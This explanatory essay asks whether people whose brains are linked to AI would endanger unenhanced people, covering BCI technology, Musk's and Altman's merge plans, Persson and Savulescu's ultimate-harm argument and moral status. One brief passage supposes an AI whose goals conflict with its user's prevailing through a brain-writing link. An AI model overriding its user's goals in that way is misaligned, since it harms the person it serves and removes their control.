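# Brain-computer interfaces joined to AI, and whether enhanced people would endanger the unenhanced

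## Brain-computer interfaces, enhancement, and the question of a distinct risk

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that turns brain activity into commands for a computer, stimulates the brain, or does both. The term dates from 1973, and for most of the time since, developers intended BCIs for patients, especially those who could no longer move or speak. Nearly all implants still go to such patients. But some founders of BCI companies also want healthy people to use the devices to join their minds to artificial intelligence. The best known are Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink in 2016, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who co-founded Merge Labs. If they succeed, some people will have brains linked to AI and others will not. Would the linked people endanger the rest, and would they be any more dangerous than people who use the same AI on a laptop?

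### How a brain-computer interface works

In *Brain-computer interface*, a review for clinicians, Jain, Raveendran and colleagues (2026) divide a BCI into three parts. A sensor picks up neural activity. Software cleans the signal and extracts features from it, such as the strength of a rhythm in a scalp recording or the firing rate of a single neuron (Wolpaw, *Brain computer interfaces*). A decoder, now usually a trained AI model, translates those features into an output such as a cursor movement, a word or a command to a robotic arm. The user sees the output and adjusts, forming a feedback loop.

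*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) follows a man, called T15, whose brain implant lets a computer turn his attempts to speak into text. He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and he can no longer speak clearly. In 2023 surgeons put four small arrays of 64 electrodes each into the part of his brain that drives the muscles of speech. When he tries to say a sentence, the system takes two measurements from each of the 256 electrodes every 20 milliseconds: the number of voltage spikes, which come from neurons firing nearby, and the power of the signal in the frequency band where spikes occur. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses these measurements to estimate the probability of each of the 39 speech sounds of American English.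 A language model then finds the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000, and the words appear on a screen while he is still trying to talk.

T15 then reads the sentence, fixes wrong words by looking at on-screen buttons or steering a cursor with imagined hand movements, and rates how close the text came to what he meant. He corrected about 13% of his 183,060 sentences this way. The sentences he confirms become training data, and the system keeps retraining the decoder in the background because his brain signals shift slowly over time. Users also learn, and *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review of rehabilitation research, describes feedback as how they refine their control.

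T15's electrodes sit inside the brain, while other sensors stay outside the skull, and both placements have drawbacks. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, is cheap, portable and fast, but according to Jain and colleagues it locates activity only to within a few centimetres. Functional magnetic resonance imaging tracks blood flow and locates activity more precisely, but it needs a scanner and its signal peaks three to six seconds after the neurons fire. Implanted electrodes can pick out a single neuron, and their signal-to-noise ratio is about a hundred times that of a scalp recording. Between these extremes, surgeons can lay electrodes on the surface of the brain or thread them into a large vein that drains it.

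Implants sample only a small part of the brain. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001% of it. Aleph is developing an ultrasound sensor that needs no surgery, so it has an interest in making electrodes look inadequate, but the limitation is real. A narrow sample is enough for moving a cursor, because the relevant neurons sit close together, but it may not be enough for anything like reading a train of thought.

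All of this is reading, which means recording signals from the brain. Writing means sending signals into the brain by stimulating it, and the standard example is the visual prosthesis. *ViBE* (2026), a paper on modelling the brain's response to images, describes the usual sequence. A camera captures the scene, software predicts a pattern of stimulation, and implanted electrodes deliver that pattern to the visual system. The patient sees spots of light, called phosphenes, and has to recognise a doorway or a face from them. Neuralink's version, Blindsight, would stimulate the visual cortex directly. Musk said in January 2026 that it was ready for a first human patient once regulators agreed. At the end of October, *Elon Musk says Neuralink’s brain implants could help people with paralysis* (Priyadarshini, 2026) still described it as one of the company's ambitions.

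### Restoring a function and enhancing one

Engineers and ethicists use the word "enhance" differently. BNCI Horizon 2020, a European project that drew up a roadmap for BCI research, lists "enhance" as one of six uses for the devices. Its example is a monitor that alerts drivers when their attention lapses, which keeps them at an ordinary level of alertness. In the debate about merging with AI, enhancement means raising a healthy person's abilities above their ordinary level. A third, robotic arm, which the project lists under "supplement", fits that meaning better.

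The same hardware can be used for restoration or enhancement. T15's implant restores speech he lost to ALS, and it has let him keep a full-time job. A healthy person would speak more slowly and less accurately with the implant than without it. Nearly all the striking results so far come from patients, and they do not show that the devices would enhance anyone else. The visual prosthesis might begin as restoration and become enhancement. Early versions would give a blind person low-resolution sight, but Musk has suggested that later ones could show infrared or ultraviolet light, which nobody sees naturally.

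### Three degrees of joining a person to AI

Talk of "merging" with AI covers at least three arrangements, and they differ a good deal in how much of them exists.

In the loosest connection, which nearly everybody has, a person types or speaks to an AI system and reads or hears the answer. The system may be a chatbot or an AI agent, which carries out a task of many steps by itself once instructed. Either way, the information passes through the person's eyes, ears, fingers and voice.

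In a closer arrangement, AI sits inside the decoder or acts on its output. Such systems exist today, mostly in trials and laboratories, and they differ in how much the AI contributes. In T15's system, the AI recovers words that he was already trying to say. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, summarised in the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, an AI "copilot" contributed some of the action by helping people steer a cursor or a robotic arm with scalp recordings. In other systems, the user supplies only a goal. *NI-ACT* (2026) describes a robot that takes a single decoded intention, such as which object to grasp, and works out the movements from what its camera sees. Its tests paired brain recordings with robot demonstrations from separate sessions, so nobody was steering the robot live. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) goes further and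 forecasts agents that read brain activity continuously and act on what they infer the user wants, even on preparatory signals that come before the user is aware of having decided. The parts of such agents are under development.

In the closest arrangement, AI writes into the brain, and a narrow form of this exists. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Nagarajan, 2026) includes, among the systems that AI is changing, stimulators that adjust their own output to relieve a patient's symptoms. For vision, much of the work still happens in simulation. In the method that *Smart Navigation for Visual Prostheses in Virtual Reality* (2026) explains, a network proposes a pattern of stimulation, a simulator computes the phosphenes that a patient would see, and training adjusts the network until the simulated view conveys the scene. According to *ViBE*, the weakness of such methods is that they are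 mostly tested against images and leave out the responses of real brains.

No device puts an AI model's answer into someone's head as a thought, though popular accounts can obscure this. Noland Arbaugh was the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. In *The Merge*, a November 2026 magazine profile of him, Vance contrasts people who talk to AI through chat windows with Arbaugh, who would have it "fused right into his brain". But the implant Vance describes reads from the motor cortex and moves a cursor, so if Arbaugh asks a chatbot a question, he still reads the reply on a screen.

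### Who wants healthy people to merge with AI

Musk has been the most explicit about enhancement. He has said that implants will at some point go beyond repairing what went wrong to "augmenting intelligence and senses and bandwidth dramatically", where bandwidth is the amount of information that passes in and out of a person each second. He made the remark in June 2025 at an event for young engineers, according to LifeSiteNews' *Elon Musk says Neuralink brain implants will ‘augment human capabilities dramatically’* (2025). IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability, Teases Blindsight Augment* (2026) printed it in January 2026, next to his announcement of a next-generation "cybernetic augment". Ma (2024), in *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat*, had already reported that he called symbiosis between people and AI Neuralink's long-term goal.

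Altman's case is looser. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he wrote that a merge was "probably our best-case scenario", because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. He thought people might merge by plugging electrodes into their brains or just by becoming very close friends with a chatbot, and that phones and social media feeds had already started the process. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he expected that many people would go on living much as before while some would decide to "plug in". Merge Labs wants to connect with neurons through molecules and ultrasound, without implanted electrodes. Its stated aims, quoted in Gülen's *OpenAI secures largest stake in $250 million Merge Labs seed round* (2026), range from restoring lost abilities to exploring what people can create "alongside advanced AI".

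*Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's effort to build superintelligent AI, wants to put off having children until a device like Neuralink's can augment their intelligence.

### What would make the risk distinct

A distinct risk is a danger from enhanced people that would be absent or much smaller if those people used the same AI without a brain interface. For example, someone with a brain implant might direct an AI agent to break into a bank's computers and steal its funds. If the same person could have done this from a keyboard, with the same agent, permissions and money, then the danger came from the agent and the person who misused it, and removing the implant would have protected nobody.

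If typing an instruction takes one minute and the agent then works for eight hours, an interface that cut the minute to one second would shorten the whole job by about 0.2%. The gain could be much larger in tasks where a person has to respond from moment to moment, such as piloting an aircraft. If merging includes close friendship with a chatbot, as in Altman's broadest sense, then the screen user has merged too, and merging does not distinguish that person from someone using a brain-computer interface.

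Four things have to hold together before enhanced people pose a distinct risk:

1. The interface gives its users a real advantage over people who use the same AI through a screen.
2. The human being contributes something to the joint result that the AI alone does not supply.
3. Only some people have access to the interface.
4. Some motive or institution turns the advantage against the people who lack it.

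Laboratory measurements provide the most direct evidence about the advantage. Researchers can measure a BCI's information transfer rate, the number of bits per second a user conveys, which accounts for both speed and accuracy, and compare it with the rate for a mouse, a keyboard or a voice. Experiments on memory, attention and skill test for other kinds of advantage. The size of any advantage depends on the baseline. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, healthy participants hit targets 2.1 times as fast using a BCI with an AI copilot as they did using the same BCI without one, but this comparison doesn't show whether either would be faster than a hand on a mouse.

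The human contribution deserves more attention than it gets, because a joint system can perform well while the person in it does very little. A paralysed participant in the same study could not complete a task with a robotic arm unaided, but succeeded 93% of the time with the copilot. That success rate doesn't show how much he contributed. Nagarajan warns that when AI dominates the movement of such an arm, the score can rise while the user's control shrinks, and proposes experiments that hold the decoded brain signal constant and vary only the assistance. Tests of enhanced people should also run the AI with no brain signal. If the AI does equally well alone, anyone with access to it has the same power, with or without an implant.

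Musk's own forecast complicates the case for a distinct risk. He has said that even if human IQ rose to 1,000, digital systems would exceed it by a factor of a billion. The human would then add little raw intelligence to the AI. A person might still supply goals, or the legal authority to sign a contract or give an order. But people can do that with a keyboard, so these contributions add to a distinct risk only if a brain link conveys them better.

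Very few people have access to brain-computer interfaces for now, and those who do are patients. Neuralink had worked with more than thirty participants by November 2026, when US regulators approved a later-stage trial for which people with ALS may be eligible. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that the device remains investigational. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes a much wider ambition, a way for "anyone" to interact with AI. Some people might go without a device because they cannot get one and others because they refuse it, and the two problems call for different remedies. The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix told an audience at the TED 2026 conference that refusal would not last. He predicted that a colleague would get the technology first and that the holdouts would eventually give in, as they did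 with smartphones, according to a Politico passage that caltrek reposted in *BCIs & Neurotechnology News and Discussions*. If he is right, the gap might close by itself, though under pressure that many would resent.

An advantage can also exist, and stay exclusive, without hurting anyone. A surgeon with steadier hands than her colleagues, for example, benefits her patients. Harm could follow only if enhanced people wanted to use their advantage against others, if an employer, army or state gave them reason to, or if an attacker took control of a device and acted through its owner. Relevant sources include security research, scenario studies and historical cases in which one group gained a lasting advantage over another. Philosophical argument is also relevant, because enhanced people might sincerely come to believe that their interests count for more than other people's.

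## Arguments that joining brains to AI would give some people power over others

Brain links might give their owners power over other people. Owners might be able to send information to machines faster, react more quickly, coordinate with each other in secret, use better AI that comes with the link, or design still better links. One test for each of these is how much power an owner would lose if a surgeon removed the implant and the owner went back to a laptop running the same AI. Usually the loss would be small, though there are exceptions.

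### Faster output

Musk argues for merging with AI mostly as a way to speed up human output, because people take in far more through their eyes than they send out through their fingers and voices. At a summit in Dubai in 2017, he said a closer merger was "mostly about the bandwidth" and "particularly output", according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk says human brains need to merge with AI*. Muskwiki's *Human–AI symbiosis*, a page on a fan site, quotes his later estimate that a person's output averages less than one bit per second over a day. But that average includes the hours when people are asleep or have nothing to say, and a faster channel would not give them more to say.

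Faster output seems most useful to a person commanding many AI agents at once. If each agent works for eight hours on an instruction that takes a minute to type, one person can keep 480 agents busy. If the instruction takes a second, the same person can keep 28,800 busy, which could give them a lot of power. But a laptop user can get the same result by telling one agent to instruct the rest. Instructing all 28,800 personally would require thinking of a sensible instruction every second for eight hours, and a device that reads the motor cortex would not speed up that thinking.

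### Faster reaction

A decoder can detect an intended movement in the brain before the finger moves, so a person with an implant might react a fraction of a second sooner than someone pressing a button. Processing reduces that advantage (T15's decoder updates every 80 milliseconds), but it might still be enough to beat a human opponent in a dogfight between remotely piloted drones. A fully automatic drone could beat both pilots, though, because it doesn't have to wait for a human to react.

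The speed of a brain-computer interface matters most where a rule requires a human to take part in the decision. If an army requires a person to approve every strike, an officer who approves by thought could get through more strikes in an hour than one who clicks, without breaking the rule. Faster approval is more plausibly a distinct risk than faster output, but the gain may be small. If checking the target takes twenty seconds and the click takes half a second, removing the click saves about 2% of the time. An officer could go much faster only by skipping the check, which is also possible with a mouse. Agents that act on preparatory brain signals would be more worrying, because they would leave the officer no time to reconsider.

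### Secret coordination

Several people with linked brains might agree on a plan while sitting in a room full of colleagues, without speaking or touching a phone. A simpler version would only need to read signals from one person's brain. A decoder would turn that person's intended speech into text, and a hidden earpiece would play it as speech to someone else. That would help someone cheat in an exam or a negotiation. It would help people planning a coup less, because they have weeks to talk in private and can already use encrypted messages. The link might even be less private than a whisper, because the signals pass through software that somebody else may control, and systems like T15's keep a user's sentences to retrain the decoder.

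In a more ambitious version of the argument, people share thoughts directly and act almost as one mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason to doubt this in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on the dangers of machines smarter than people. Computers can exchange files because they store data in standard formats, but each brain develops its own way of representing complex ideas. A pattern of activity that represents such an idea in one brain would mean nothing in another. Two people's brains might learn to interpret each other's signals with long practice, but they would in effect be learning a new language when the people already share one.

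### Better AI for people with implants

A company that sold both implants and AI could keep its best models for people who wore its device. Commercial ties between the two industries are forming. OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs and plans to work with it on scientific foundation models (large AI models trained on research data) and "other frontier tools". OpenAI did not say in its announcement that implant users would get better models than everyone else.

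If a company did restrict its models this way, people with implants could gain real power. But that power would come from the model, and the implant would only qualify them to use it. A laptop user with the same account would have the same power, so the remedy would be a rule about who may use the model.

The exception would be an AI that worked best with brain data. If it learned from brain signals what its user was about to want but couldn't put into words, it might serve the user better than any typed request could. OpenAI does expect AI to "interpret intent" and adapt to individuals, but its reason is that brain signals are limited and noisy. Much of the AI's work would therefore be recovering an instruction that a keyboard already transmits accurately.

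### Enhanced people improving their own enhancement

Engineers with implants might design better implants, use those to design still better ones, and leave everyone else behind. Suppose each generation of implant makes the engineers *r* times as fast, but the next generation takes *c* times as much work to design. Each design then takes *c*/*r* times as long as the one before, so the process speeds up only if *r* is greater than *c*. If *r* is 1.5 and *c* is 1.2, each design takes 80% as long as the one before. If the two values are swapped, each takes 25% longer.

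Surgery and clinical trials slow the cycle further. If design takes two years and trials take three, doubling the designers' speed shortens the cycle only from five years to four. AI can improve without waiting for people to recover from surgery. Altman describes a loop in which people without implants build more computing power and run AI on it, and the AI works out how to build better chips.

Early users might also gain a lead that latecomers could not buy. Tech Times UK's *Meta's AI Boss Is Putting off Parenthood* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang wants to wait for brain-computer interfaces before having children. He reasons that young brains are more plastic, meaning that they reorganise more readily, so a child who grew up with a device might learn to use it in ways an adult never could. This is a guess about devices that do not exist. If it is right, the advantage would come from the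 brain link itself and an adult with a laptop could not match it, which is true of few other routes discussed here.

### Persson and Savulescu on "ultimate harm"

The routes so far concern a gap between people with a brain link and people without one. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu worried about something else in a 2008 paper, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*. They feared that enhancement, whether by drugs, implants or genetic changes, would help a few wicked people destroy everyone. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their five-step summary before attacking it. In paraphrase, it runs:

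1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. As science advances, small groups and even single people become able to harm millions, for example with biological weapons. Cognitive enhancement would speed up the advance.
3. Even if only a tiny fraction of people are immoral enough to want such harm, a huge population is bound to contain some of them, unless moral enhancement becomes widespread.
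4. Moral enhancement on the necessary scale is not possible now and probably won't be soon.
5. So scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement makes it worse still until effective moral enhancement arrives.

They use "moral enhancement" to mean making people more altruistic and fair, including by drugs or genetic changes, and "ultimate harm" to mean an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever.

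The kind of act Persson and Savulescu fear would kill enhanced and unenhanced people alike. Their argument therefore applies even if everyone has access to the technology, and wider access would make the danger worse. This gives people a reason to restrict the technology, even though the fear of an enhanced elite is a reason to give it to everybody.

Harris objects most strongly to the first premise. Persson and Savulescu pointed to the 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech, where one man killed 32 people within minutes, and said that almost nobody gets the chance to save 32 lives so quickly. Harris calls this absurd. Someone who raises the alarm in a burning school may save more lives than that. In 2009, a passenger named Jasper Schuringa jumped on a man trying to set off a bomb on a plane carrying 290 people, and probably saved everyone on board.

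Persson and Savulescu (2011) make the stronger argument on this point, replying in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that people have more opportunities to do great harm than to prevent it. Anyone who drives through a city could plough into a crowd on any day, but a person can save a crowd only when something is threatening it. They compare a life to a house of cards, which needs nearly all its cards to stand and falls if someone removes one.

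Laws and security measures can stop wicked people from acting without improving anyone's character. This weakens the third premise, which treats widespread moral enhancement as the only way to stop them. Persson and Savulescu themselves mention pilots, doctors and chefs, whom such measures keep from abusing their power over hundreds of lives.

The second premise does not depend on implants. Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* quotes the 2008 paper on the prospect that one person could end all life: "with cognitive enhancement by traditional means alone, we may soon be there." Traditional means are things like education. If education is enough, the argument gives no way to tell how much danger a brain link would add, which could be anything from negligible to large.

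### How the odds change with the number of capable people

The third premise has a simple mathematical form. Let *p* be the chance that one capable person causes a catastrophe in a given year, and *N* the number of capable people. The chance that one person does not is 1 − *p*. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the chance that at least one does is

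*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is one in a million, the yearly risk rises from about 0.1% with a thousand capable people to about 63% with a million, even if nobody becomes more wicked.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same formula to model how long civilisation would survive. To estimate *N*, the number of people who might be able to exploit a civilisation-ending technique if somebody discovered one, he searched a medical database for people who had published on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He found about 180,000 names on five or more papers. If each person had a one-in-a-million chance per year of using such a technique, civilisation would have an even chance of lasting 3.8 years, according to a follow-up paper, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021). The follow-up also considers people who could hire the scientists.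 If a plague cost a billion dollars to make, 2,755 people and families could afford one, and civilisation would have an even chance of lasting 251 years.

These estimates depend on the assumed figure of one in a million, which nobody has measured. Publishing five papers is also a rough test of whether someone could build and deliver a plague. The model does show how quickly a tiny individual risk adds up.

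In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) applies the same reasoning to accidents. If 500 people each had a 1% chance per decade of pressing a doomsday button by mistake, the chance of disaster within the decade would be 99%. Torres also explains that the risk depends on people's motives as well as on how many are capable of causing a disaster. Most terrorists want something that requires humanity to survive, such as territory or a state. A world of pacifists who all own terrible weapons might be safer than a world of psychopaths who share one. Enhancement could even make each person less likely to cause a disaster by mistake, because studies link higher general intelligence with fewer accidents.

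The formula also assumes independence, which means that one person's decision tells you nothing about anyone else's. In practice, capable people may depend on the same safeguard, such as the refusal training of a popular AI model. Suppose the safeguard works in 99 years out of 100 and nobody can do any harm. In the remaining year it fails, and each person has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. The average risk per person is still one in a million a year, but the total looks very different:

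| Capable people | Yearly risk if they act independently | Yearly risk if all depend on one safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.095% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.63% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1.0% |

The assumption hardly matters for small groups, but for a million people it raises the risk from 1% to 63%. In the year the shared safeguard fails, though, about a hundred people would make an attempt, and defenders would face them all at once.

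The total risk can be higher than it would be if people's risks were independent. A population of a million with an average risk of one in a million might contain one person who is certain to act and 999,999 who never would, which makes the total risk 100%. Sotos makes a similar point about someone who acquires the technology specifically to use it.

Whether a brain link poses a distinct risk depends on how many more people it would make capable of mass harm. AI on a screen already threatens to add a great many. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI* describes an essay in which Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, recalls the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway and warns that a "genius in everyone's pocket" could remove a barrier to such attacks. In 2011, Persson and Savulescu listed AI among the means of ultimate harm, and Sotos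 notes that machines able to end civilisation by themselves would also count towards *N*.

If a thousand people were already capable and implants added another thousand, the yearly risk would double from 0.1% to 0.2%. If AI had already made a million people capable, the same thousand would add less than 0.04 percentage points, but only because the risk was already very high. Someone with an implant counts toward the added thousand only if they could not have done the same thing by typing to the AI. It is hard to think of anyone who would qualify if the implant only sped up typing.

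### Replies to Persson and Savulescu

Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, argues that Persson and Savulescu's position creates a dilemma. Biological moral enhancement would need major scientific advances, and cognitive enhancement may be the quickest way to get them. Wicked people could misuse cognitive enhancement if research continues, but stopping the research would prevent the moral enhancement that is supposed to save everyone.

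Fenton also thinks they undervalue what science could still do. They had compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, which would be a crazy bet. Fenton replies that the gain is small only for people who already live well, and could be enormous for someone facing disease or crop failure. Holding back also has dangers. If climate change threatens human survival and only cleverer scientists can stop it, refusing to enhance them might be fatal. She adds, following the philosopher Allen Buchanan, that enhancement need not set people against each other, since a clever person often benefits from having clever colleagues.

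In their answer to Fenton, Persson and Savulescu defended giving special weight to even a slight risk of a major catastrophe. *The current debate*, a later contribution, finds that answer largely successful but says it left Fenton's trap untouched. But Persson and Savulescu addressed the trap in their exchange with Harris, where they wrote that it would hardly be coherent to halt research that might be needed to find moral enhancement, and asked why people could not pursue both. That position is sensible, but it gives up most of the case against cognitive enhancement and leaves a case for spending more on moral enhancement.

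Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, question whether anyone can pursue either kind of enhancement without the other. They say cognitive enhancement aims at a flourishing mind, which needs wisdom as well as knowledge. They imagine Derek, who memorises sports statistics until he can no longer manage his friendships or make everyday decisions. His mind is not flourishing, even though he knows more facts than most people. Wisdom is also a moral good, and many philosophers hold that nobody can be both wise and wicked. Improving moral emotions also means improving judgement, since gratitude, for example, involves judging that someone has done you a favour.

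This works better as a point about words than as reassurance about brain implants. A company could sell a device that sharpened memory or sped up output without making anyone wiser. Carter and Gordon could deny that this was cognitive enhancement, but the buyer would be just as dangerous. Their advice to drop the labels is more useful. They would ask what each enhancement improves, whether it would lead people to treat one another better or worse, and whether it would make destructive technology easier to create or use. The answers would be very different for a faster cursor and an implant that improved scientific reasoning.

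Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2022), include brain-computer interfaces among the enhancements they discuss and propose a way out of Fenton's trap. Researchers working on moral enhancement would receive cognitive enhancement first, under regulation. Once they had developed a safe and effective moral treatment, members of the public who first accepted it could receive cognitive enhancement too. The plan relies on these researchers being trustworthy before any treatment exists to make them so. It also controls only enhancements provided by clinics, so someone planning mass murder could avoid the moral treatment by using a chatbot instead of an implant.

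### Merging as protection against AI

Musk and Altman instead fear that AI will leave human beings behind, and they regard merging with it as a defence. Musk told the makers of an HBO documentary series that people must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI, according to Axios' *Elon Musk*. He reasons that people need enough bandwidth to stay in the loop, according to the fan site Muskwiki. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* similarly argues that people will struggle to keep their "collective grasp on the world" without some fusion of human and machine.

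Altman's argument is about rivalry between species and has less to do with speed. His remedy is "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Otherwise, he thinks, humans may turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then has no further role.

Joining a brain to an AI would not in itself make either side care about the other, because the link only carries signals. People belong to a single species and have still fought wars throughout their history. If an AI's goals conflicted with its user's, connecting the two would not resolve the conflict, and a link that could write into the brain might let the AI's goals prevail. By May 2026, Altman was writing that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", a goal that does not require merging. The Nation (2026) contrasts this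 remark with his earlier essay.

Even if merging with AI worked as a defence, it would protect only the people who merged. Everyone else would have to keep up with both the machines and the merged people, so a technology that its makers intend as protection could become a threat to those without it.

### The human as the slow part

Musk's argument assumes that a faster connection would keep people useful. If a person thinks for sixty seconds and types for ten, and the AI then works for ten, the task takes eighty seconds. A perfect brain link would remove the typing and cut the total to seventy, but a rival who let the AI decide everything would finish in ten. As AI gets faster, the person's thinking takes up a larger share of the total, so a rival can save a larger share of the time by leaving the person out.

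It might still be worth waiting for the person if their judgement improved the result or the law required their consent. Experiments on people working with AI can test whether their judgement helps. But a higher-bandwidth interface does not improve anyone's judgement, and it barely changes the incentive to take the person out of the process.

Bostrom had made a similar criticism in *Superintelligence*, long before the current wave of implant companies. Implants carry medical risks such as infection and bleeding, which a paralysed patient may reasonably accept and a healthy person may not. Healthy people can already get most of the benefits through their ordinary senses. The retina sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting them. Sending in more data would not help much unless the parts that interpret it also improved, and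 those make up nearly the whole brain. Bostrom argued that by the time engineers had replaced all those parts, they would have built an artificial general intelligence. His argument is strongest against devices that feed information into the brain, and part of it would not apply to an implant that improved memory or attention directly.

### Whether the person would survive

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider worries about people who merge completely with AI by replacing more and more of their brains with chips. Nobody knows whether chips can support consciousness. Even if they can, the mind at the end of the process might not be the one that began it, in which case the original person has died and something else has taken their place. This concern applies to the deep merge that would be needed to keep pace with AI, but not to devices that read signals from an intact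 brain, as today's implants do. The kinds of merging that are safest for the user may therefore offer the least protection.

Schneider's concern is for the person who merges, but it also matters for other people. If the original mind were gone, the remaining system would still have a human name, a bank account, a vote and perhaps a seat on a board. Other people would go on treating it as a person entitled to them, a standing that a chatbot on a laptop doesn't have. This is about as speculative as anything in the debate, but the risk would come from the merge itself.

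Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* extends the objection from individuals to the species. It argues that even the outcome Altman considers good would mean human extinction, because he expects people to "design our own descendants". Whether that counts as a catastrophe depends partly on whether anyone is forced to change. Separately, some philosophers ask whether such descendants could claim a higher moral status than ordinary people.

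### Smarter people as a safeguard

Some of the people most afraid of AI want to enhance humans for a different reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found research on AI alignment, wants an international halt to developing superhuman AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares suggest making people smarter so that someone might solve alignment, which they think is beyond today's researchers. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has also worked on alignment, compared methods of doing this in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). He considered several kinds of brain interface but saw more promise in genetic engineering.

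Musk wants a faster connection between a person and an AI, whereas Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen want people who think better without an AI attached. Their argument supports brain interfaces only if some future device improves thinking itself, since most existing ones are connections. Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen's plan would also be slow, because a child born after genetic enhancement would take about twenty years to become a researcher. That is one reason the plan is paired with a halt.

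A device that did improve thinking would pass the laptop test, because the person would keep the added ability after closing the laptop. Such a device is therefore the most plausible source of a distinct risk and also the most plausible safeguard. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, says Harris regards cognitive enhancement as the best prospect of self-defence against disaster. But a brilliant researcher who could make AI safe could probably also make it more powerful, and there is no guarantee which they would choose to do.

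## Arguments about moral status: whether enhanced people could claim higher rights

Some philosophers worry that enhanced people might gain the right to harm others as well as the power to do so. If joining a brain to AI gave someone a higher moral status than everyone else, that person might be justified in using ordinary people roughly as scientists now use monkeys.

Moral status is how much a being counts for its own sake. A rock has none, so smashing it doesn't wrong it. Tormenting a sheep does wrong the sheep, but a child has higher status, and saving the sheep from a fire instead of the child would be a terrible mistake. A being's status determines how others should treat it and doesn't depend on how well it behaves, so a saint and a thief have the same status because both are persons. Raising someone's status is therefore different from the moral enhancement that Persson and Savulescu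 want. A post-person is a hypothetical being with higher moral status than an ordinary person.

### One threshold or several

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan doubts that there is any moral status above personhood. He treats personhood as a threshold. On the Kantian account he favours, a being crosses it if it can act on reasons, answer for its actions and hold others to account. Some people do this much better than others, yet hardly anyone thinks that good reasoners have a stronger right to life than bad ones. Buchanan calls the idea that all persons have the same status the moral equality assumption. On this view, a person whose reasoning was improved by technology would still have the same status as everyone else.

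The opposite view is that moral status rises with capacity. Few people accept this for human beings, because it would rank some above others. Agar's *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* takes a position in between, using a distinction from the philosopher Thomas Douglas. Let *c* be a being's capacity for reasoning and *S*(*c*) its moral status.

- With a strong threshold at *t*, *S*(*c*) is the same for every *c* above *t*, however large.
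- With weak thresholds at *t*₁ and *t*₂, *S*(*c*) is the same everywhere between them and jumps at *t*₂.

Agar compares weak thresholds to the classes in a language school. Students in the intermediate class vary a good deal, and only a large difference puts a student in another class.

If *t*₂ is above the intelligence of any human who has ever lived, Buchanan's and Agar's views both imply that all persons alive today have equal moral status. Their equality is therefore evidence against a sliding scale, but it can't settle which of the two views is right.

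Buchanan also thinks of persons as inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice them to benefit others, and it is hard to see how any being could have a higher status than that. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, replies that hardly anyone believes in absolute inviolability. Suppose it is permissible to kill one innocent person if nothing else would save about a thousand from murder. McMahan then imagines "supra-persons", who exceed humans mentally by more than humans exceed the cleverest animals, and who live longer and can enjoy life more. It might be permissible to kill one ordinary person to save only 900 or 950 supra-persons, while killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people. A higher status is therefore conceivable, but on these numbers a supra-person would be worth at most about two ordinary people, a far smaller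 gap than most people see between themselves and a monkey.

McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that having more of an ability people already have would not raise anyone's moral status. But he thinks a new ability might, and compares this to the way self-consciousness developed out of simpler capacities in animals. One of his examples is a being that could experience other people's mental states directly while reflecting on them from its own point of view, which might be a better basis for moral behaviour than empathy. A brain link seems better suited to providing this ability than any other in the debate, though no device comes close, and Bostrom's point that brains store ideas differently suggests it would be very hard.

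McMahan mainly discusses a problem for anyone who ties moral status to mental ability. Most people believe that humans with the most severe cognitive disabilities have the same moral protection as anyone else, although some of these humans have mental capacities no higher than a chimpanzee's. If that belief is right, moral status does not simply follow mental capacity, and increasing someone's capacity need not raise their status. McMahan thinks nobody has reconciled the belief with how people treat animals. He also distrusts any theory that happens to give ordinary humans the highest status permanently, which he calls "too congenial to be true".

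### DeGrazia's people of 2145

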